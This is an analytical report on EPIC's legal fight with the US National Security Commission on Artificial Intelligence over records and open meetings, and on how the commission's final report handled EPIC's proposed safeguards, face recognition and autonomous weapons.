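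Those lines describe China. The author argued that the United States still invented most core technology but that China adopted it faster, because it had fewer older systems to replace, a huge market and government support. Chinese facial recognition companies earned their early revenue from police contracts and could then use the same technology and data for other products. The remark that "having streets carpeted with cameras is good infrastructure for smart cities" was made in this context.

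EPIC also wrote that the report highlighted the "draconian" consequences of China's use of AI. The relevant slide lists five steps by which China's social credit system could *become* draconian, such as scoring people on predicted behaviour. On nearby slides, the author argues that Western media had exaggerated the system and that local trials had so far had little effect.

EPIC could still criticize the presentation. The author mostly treated surveillance as a source of commercial advantage, and complained that American medical AI projects were "mired" in health privacy rules and drug regulation. But the author also warned that China's real-name registration destroyed anonymity online, and wanted China and the United States to discuss norms on fairness and data privacy. The commissioners received the slides but may not have agreed with them.

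### Working papers and commissioners' emails

The release of 30 April 2020 gave the public its first look at the working groups. EPIC found only one reference to the privacy risks of AI in the records it received that spring. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of organizational papers, contains an early plan for five working groups. The planners listed "Overcoming privacy concerns" under a group on using AI for the benefit of citizens and the economy, and "How to accelerate acceptance and excitement" under another on preparing citizens for AI. The wording suggests that the planners saw privacy as an obstacle to adoption, though it is only a few words on slides, and the commission later settled on four different groups.

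The same papers include draft biographies "as of December 17, 2018" for thirteen of the eventual fifteen commissioners, all except Clyburn and Christopher Darby, the head of In-Q-Tel. EPIC sent Congress its letter about appointments two days later, which was probably too late to influence those thirteen seats.

Another record was a briefing on best practices for advisory commissions that the commission received in early 2019. According to EPIC, the briefing contained no recommendations about transparency or public participation. In a presentation on AI in the workplace, an outside party endorsed automated job screening by HireVue, a company about which EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

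The redactions make it hard to follow the commission's reasoning. In Bajraktari's status updates to the commissioners (NSCAI, 2020), the commission left the staffing news readable but blacked out whole passages as internal deliberation. It also withheld a 50-page draft report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where Work was a senior counselor. In the index for that release (NSCAI, 2020), the commission said it withheld the draft to protect confidential commercial information, but it also linked to the published version.

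The commissioners' emails, which began to arrive in November 2020, are mostly about logistics. On 19 May 2019 Schmidt wrote that his airplane had broken down and that he would miss the start of the next day's plenary meeting. Others show more of how the commission worked. In one released by NSCAI (2020), a staff member sent Moore, of Google, a draft agenda and framework for a working group, and planned to show the agenda to Schmidt and Horvitz once Moore was comfortable with it. In April 2019, about six weeks after the first plenary meeting, Schmidt was already replying to an email about extending the commission's mandate (NSCAI, 2020).

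In January 2021 EPIC said that Schmidt's emails illustrated his "close relationship with members of Congress". Later that month NSCAI (2021) released an email of 30 June 2019 in which Schmidt thanked Senate staff for hosting a briefing and wrote that he and Work were "delighted" and "a little shocked" by the turnout. Staff of both Senate leaders, Mitch McConnell and Chuck Schumer, were on the thread. The email supports a milder description than EPIC's, because a commission that Congress created would normally brief Senate staff, though the public had no comparable access that summer.

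The disclosure most relevant to Schmidt's private interests was the length of his ethics form, which EPIC reported was 38 pages. Such forms are usually about a dozen pages long. The length suggests that he had extensive holdings or positions to report, but it does not show which of them conflicted with the commission's work.

The *American Prospect* mentioned EPIC's request in an article on Schmidt's role in Rebellion Defense, a company that sold AI systems to the Defense Department and that the magazine called "a shadowy defense startup." EPIC's notice of the article includes no reply from Schmidt or the commission and does not explain what the magazine took from the records. The lawsuit seems to have attracted more press attention than the documents did, since all ten news items on EPIC's case page date from 2019, before the first release.

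### Open meetings

The commission had begun to engage more with the public before the court ordered it to. In March 2020 NSCAI promised to present recommendations to the public every quarter. In May it published advice on COVID-19 contact tracing, recommending data minimization, explicit consent and regulation by the Federal Trade Commission. On 28 May NSCAI (2020) called for written comments, due by 30 September, to inform its final report.

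The call came four days before the FACA ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted it. The lawsuit as a whole may have contributed, because the commission had already lost on FOIA and was waiting for the judge to rule on its meetings.

The ruling's effect on the meetings is much clearer. The commission had held its first five plenary meetings, up to January 2020, in private. On 6 July 2020, five weeks after the ruling, it announced a public meeting for 20 July. It streamed the meeting and posted a recording and the papers. It held another public meeting on 8 October, also online, and announced its meetings in the Federal Register.

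The change is clearest in how the commission adopted its reports. It finished the interim report at a closed meeting in October 2019. In January 2021 it voted in public on a full draft of the final report, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), and it approved the final version at another open meeting on 1 March.

The public still saw only the last stage of the work. The commission approved recommendations at its first open meeting, so its members must have done most of the preparation beforehand. According to the commission's 2019 talking points, the working groups were to "research, analyze, and recommend". The only open meetings EPIC mentions are plenary meetings, so the working groups probably continued to meet in private.

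### The settlement

On 7 July 2021 EPIC announced that it had settled with the commission. The agreement resolved EPIC's claim for attorney's fees, which FOIA allows a court to award to a requester who has substantially prevailed. The announcement did not give the amount or include a statement from the commission. EPIC called the lawsuit a "winning case" that had forced the commission to hold public meetings and release its records. The court dismissed the case that month.

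The commission had used Exemption 5 to withhold drafts and staff research. In June 2020 the judge left open whether the commission was entitled to do so, and EPIC's list of court documents contains no ruling on the question.

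## EPIC's comments of September 2020 and the commission's final report

The lawsuit let EPIC see more of the commission's work, but EPIC also wanted to change what the commission recommended. Its main attempt came on 30 September 2020, the last day for public comments on the final report. In EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020), senior counsel John Davisson and a fellow, Ben Winters, asked the commission to do four things:

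- use the Universal Guidelines and the OECD principles as a baseline, and turn them into binding duties for federal agencies;
- urge Congress to enact AI safeguards for the whole government;
- recommend a ban on buying commercial AI unless the system is necessary for a valid public purpose, thoroughly vetted and backed by strong accountability measures;
- say which of its recommendations applied only to defense and national security and which reached further.

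### Turning principles into duties

EPIC began with what it and the commission agreed on. In its *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the commission had called ethical AI "a strategic and operational necessity" and written that AI for national security must preserve the rights that the law protects. EPIC thought these statements largely matched the Universal Guidelines, which it had recommended in its letter of February 2019, and the OECD principles, which the United States had since endorsed.

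EPIC objected that nobody could enforce the commission's recommendations. Almost any agency can say that its systems reflect "American values", so EPIC wanted legal obligations. It singled out the Universal Guidelines' requirements for transparency to the people affected, identification of the responsible institution, and evaluation before deployment, along with their bans on secret profiling and general-purpose scoring.

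The first and last of these would have been very demanding for intelligence agencies, which routinely keep secret files on people. EPIC wrote that safeguards were especially important in defense and national security, so it was not thinking only of civilian agencies. But it did not say how the duties would apply to classified work or propose an exception for it. A commission whose members came largely from defense, intelligence and technology was unlikely to accept the list unless EPIC addressed classified work.

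### The 65 pages of draft law

EPIC mainly objected that the commission had treated Congress as essential for promoting AI but almost irrelevant for limiting it. In its first two quarterly reports of 2020, the commission had made dozens of legislative proposals, including a digital service academy, a reserve corps of technologists, tax credits for private AI development and hundreds of millions of dollars in new spending. It had also drafted statutory text for Congress to use, to speed up the process. EPIC counted 65 pages of this text, with 45 in the March report and 20 in the July report according to its page references.

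On responsible AI, EPIC found only five tasks for Congress:

- requiring federal agencies to share their AI training programmes with state, local and tribal governments;
- setting up a board of experts on ethical and responsible AI;
- mandating a federal strategy for documenting AI systems;
- making agencies assess their own access to AI experts;
- asking agency leaders "critical questions".

EPIC called these sensible but far short of what Congress should do. None of them would stop an agency from using a particular system.

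Page count is a crude measure, and EPIC did not break down what the 65 pages covered. Still, the commission had shown that it was able and willing to write legislation. It had also called for a "government-wide, coordinated effort" on responsible AI and for consistency between agencies, and EPIC argued that a federal statute was the strongest tool for achieving both.

### Whether it was too early to legislate

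At the public meeting of 20 July 2020, two commissioners had given reasons for holding back, and EPIC quoted both. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that people were "still learning a lot" about how to put principles such as fairness and transparency into practice. He thought it would be "challenging" to treat ethical principles as a single thing and demand that Congress legislate on them. EPIC reasonably took him to mean that it was too soon to legislate, although he did not rule out legislation later.

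Mignon Clyburn, the former communications regulator, worried instead that a law is "but a snapshot in time" and can stay static while the technology changes. She preferred "a blended approach" in which more nimble bodies would act alongside Congress.

EPIC replied that Congress had told the commission to advise on ethics, and that the commission was already urging the government to adopt AI quickly. EPIC considered it irresponsible to recommend rapid adoption without matching safeguards, because the technology would soon outpace anyone's ability to regulate it. It added that governments and civil society had already done much of the groundwork. EPIC answered Clyburn's point by saying that a statute would be "the first word, not the last", since agencies would work out the details through public rulemaking and Congress could amend the law.

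Horvitz's objection is strong for a principle like fairness. Davisson himself later acknowledged, in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics*, that people disagree widely about what such terms mean. But the objection is weaker against the duties EPIC had singled out. Congress could require an agency to name the office responsible for a system, or to evaluate the system before using it, without first defining fairness.

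EPIC's answer to Clyburn is mostly convincing too, since a general statute with detailed agency rules is close to the blended approach she described. It is less convincing for prohibitions, which agencies could interpret but not lift. EPIC's appeal to the commission's mandate is its weakest argument, because Congress had asked for advice on ethics and advice to wait would have met that request.

### Commercial AI and the evidence on face recognition

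The commission wanted agencies to adopt commercially available AI quickly. EPIC thought this conflicted with the commission's own principle that designers should consider ethics "from the earliest phase", because an agency that buys a finished product has had no part in its early design. EPIC asked that agencies first specify a public purpose, compare alternatives in a transparent process and give people unfairly harmed by the system a way to obtain redress. It also wanted Congress, agencies and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to set standards for buying and developing AI.

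EPIC cited a February 2020 report that nearly half of 142 federal agencies had experimented with AI and machine learning. Most of its evidence that such tools could be deeply flawed came from face recognition:

| Test | Result EPIC reported |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2019 | False positives up to 100 times more likely for non-white people than for white people |
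| Researchers at MIT and Stanford, 2018, three commercial tools | 34.7 percent errors for dark-skinned women, 0.8 percent for light-skinned men |
| Amazon's Rekognition, 2018 | 28 members of Congress wrongly matched to criminals |

A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. EPIC also quoted NIST's finding that Black women had higher rates of false positives in one-to-many searches, which compare one face with the faces in a database. NIST had warned that these errors could lead to false accusations.

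EPIC described two of the three results slightly imprecisely. The MIT and Stanford researchers measured how often the tools got a person's gender wrong, which is a different task from identifying someone. EPIC also wrote that Rekognition had taken the 28 members for "convicted criminals", but the article it cited describes matches to mugshots, which police normally take before any conviction. The results are for systems from 2018 and 2019, and current systems may have quite different error rates.

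Even so, the tests were good evidence that agencies should check how a face recognition system performs for different groups before they buy it. They were weaker evidence for applying the same conditions to every commercial AI product, including software for routine office work. EPIC also referred to bias in tools for sentencing and pretrial decisions, but gave no examples from military or intelligence systems.

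EPIC's last and more modest demand was that the commission say so each time it went beyond national security. The commission had made recommendations about local police, diplomacy and trade, and had criticised European privacy law in a footnote to its interim report. EPIC did not object to this wider scope, and its own request for government-wide safeguards depended on it. The commission had some authority to cover a wide range of subjects, because Congress had ended its list with any other matters "relevant to the common defense".

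### What the commission adopted and what it declined

According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the final report of March 2021 was 756 pages long, and Horvitz and Andrew Moore of Google abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. In the January draft, those chapters covered the foundations of future defense and faster AI innovation. The commission addressed the subject of EPIC's comments mostly in another chapter, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights.

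The commission did not take up EPIC's first demand. In the draft of that chapter, it mentioned neither the Universal Guidelines nor the OECD principles, and praised the ethics guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had written for the intelligence agencies. In the final version, *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commission wrote that it "will not endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what is permissible, but did not explain why. It also expressed confidence that American rules and institutions could adapt to AI, and wrote that security agencies must remain able to develop and use the technology.

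The second demand, for legislation, was more successful. *Upholding Democratic Values* lists only general steps, but *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the commission asked Congress to require AI risk assessment reports and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, describes the requirement as covering the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the intelligence agencies. The final version therefore seems somewhat stronger than the January draft, which asked Congress only to make DHS and the FBI publish civil rights and civil liberties reports on new or substantially changed systems.

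The commission was now asking Congress for a binding duty to assess AI systems, which partly answers EPIC's charge about the 65 pages. But an agency can complete an assessment and still deploy the system. In the draft, NSCAI explicitly expected agencies to document the remaining risks they had chosen to accept.

The commission also recommended more independent checks. It proposed outside testing centres, probably at national laboratories or federally funded research centres, for security systems that could affect people in the United States. Testing would be mandatory for high-stakes systems and voluntary for others. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, would be able to examine AI systems before agencies fielded them and would get more resources to do so. Each agency would also need a team to review systems before deployment.

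On commercial purchases, the commission adopted parts of EPIC's reasoning but not its conditions. It cited the same 2019 NIST study and research on gender and skin type as EPIC, and warned that face recognition "may be outpacing rules" for its proper use. It accepted that AI systems will always make some errors, such as wrongly putting a person on a no-fly list. In the draft, it asked DHS and the FBI to review whether people are told about AI use and know how to seek redress. The draft also asked the attorney general to issue guidance on due process. EPIC had wanted redress in place before an agency bought a system.

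The commission left legal limits to a proposed task force, which would look for gaps in the law and recommend legislation. In a footnote to the draft, the commission gave three examples of what the task force might consider: standards for biometric identification, government purchases of commercial AI, and federal data privacy. EPIC's third demand was therefore a possible topic for the task force.

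The final report came closest to meeting EPIC's fourth demand. The commission divided the report into a part on defense and a part on technological competition. In the chapter on rights, it gave separate principles for foreign intelligence, border security and domestic policing, and said the government should keep the legal authorities for each distinct.

It is hard to say how much of this came from EPIC. Anyone could comment, and the commission publicly posted more than 700 pages of drafts. Its chapter on rights does not credit EPIC. In its response to the final report, EPIC claimed credit for the open meetings and the records but not for any recommendation.

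### Autonomous weapons

EPIC responded in a public statement dated 2 March 2021, *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits*. It welcomed the assessments, independent auditing, stronger oversight board and task force, and repeated its warning that the commission could not "kick the can down the road". It also criticised the commission for not endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons.

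EPIC had not asked for such a ban in September, so the commission did not reject an EPIC proposal on this point. EPIC's comments do not mention autonomous weapons, and the duties it singled out from the Universal Guidelines did not include the duty to shut down a system that humans can no longer control. The omission is surprising in comments to a national security commission.

On 26 February 2021, three days before the final vote, a related group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), wrote to the commission asking it to reconsider its opposition to a ban. The center also asked the commission to support the Universal Guidelines, and was disappointed that the draft proposed no prohibitions on face surveillance in the United States. Marc Rotenberg signed the letter as the center's founder and director. He had signed EPIC's February 2019 letter as EPIC's president, but the center was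 a separate body, established by the Michael Dukakis Institute, and did not write on EPIC's behalf.

In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report, the commission gave three reasons against a global treaty:

- Countries had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which governments would be unlikely to allow.
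- Russia and China would probably ignore their commitments, so a treaty would mainly restrain the United States and its allies.

It also argued that well-designed autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets more accurately. A human had to authorize their use, but did not need to approve every later step in an attack.

The commission was less strict about verification for nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans can authorize their use and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. It admitted that such pledges would be unverifiable but thought they could still be stabilizing. The nuclear pledge was different in that it matched existing US policy and would have constrained the military little, but the commission's support for it shows that it did not consider unverifiability alone a decisive objection. Its objections about definition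 and military disadvantage probably mattered more.

The commission did not rule out later limits on specific types of weapon if countries found a way to verify compliance, and it recommended research on verification. Supporters of a ban were not satisfied. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the laws of war. The Next Web (2021) pointed out that vice chair Robert Work had earlier spoken of a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons.

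### Reactions to the report

Many in the defense world admired the report. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, called it "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission". Representative James Langevin, who chaired a House subcommittee on military technology, praised its recommendations on ethics and human rights at a hearing on 12 March.

Davisson gave Nextgov a more mixed verdict. He considered the mandatory risk assessments one of the report's most important reforms. He also supported new standards for privacy impact assessments, because agencies' compliance with the existing ones was "wildly divergent". But he was disappointed by the task force, because recommending limits had been part of the commission's job, he said, and it was passing the work to "the next advisory body". He also thought a commission with so many members from industry should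 have had more from civil society and human rights groups.

Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar criticism, according to VentureBeat. He said the commission had recognized some of the dangers but should have insisted on civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deployed AI widely. Delay was a real drawback of the task force. The commission had worked for two years and was about to dissolve, and under its recommendation Congress or the president would have to create another body before anyone proposed the limits.

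### Federal agencies' use of AI after the report

In its 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group adopted the commission's spending target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation and encouraged Congress to reach it as soon as possible.

By then the government also had an inventory of how federal agencies use AI, which partly served the purpose of EPIC's request that the public know who is responsible for a system. But the inventory had exceptions for law enforcement and commercial products, two areas that had particularly concerned EPIC. In 2024 a federal advisory committee made nonbinding recommendations to narrow both exceptions and require public summaries of how agencies use high-risk AI.

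Face recognition was also still a concern in September 2024, when the US Commission on Civil Rights published a 194-page report on its use by federal agencies. Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights* reports that the civil rights commission found the technology useful but warned that, without the right safeguards, the harm to civil rights could outweigh the benefits.

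In April 2026 another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress for rules much like those in EPIC's third demand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the group's paper on military AI, proposed that AI systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the government awards a contract. It also proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon engages a target, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defensive systems. The proposal suggests that Congress had not yet set comparable conditions for buying military AI, more than five years after EPIC asked the commission to recommend them.
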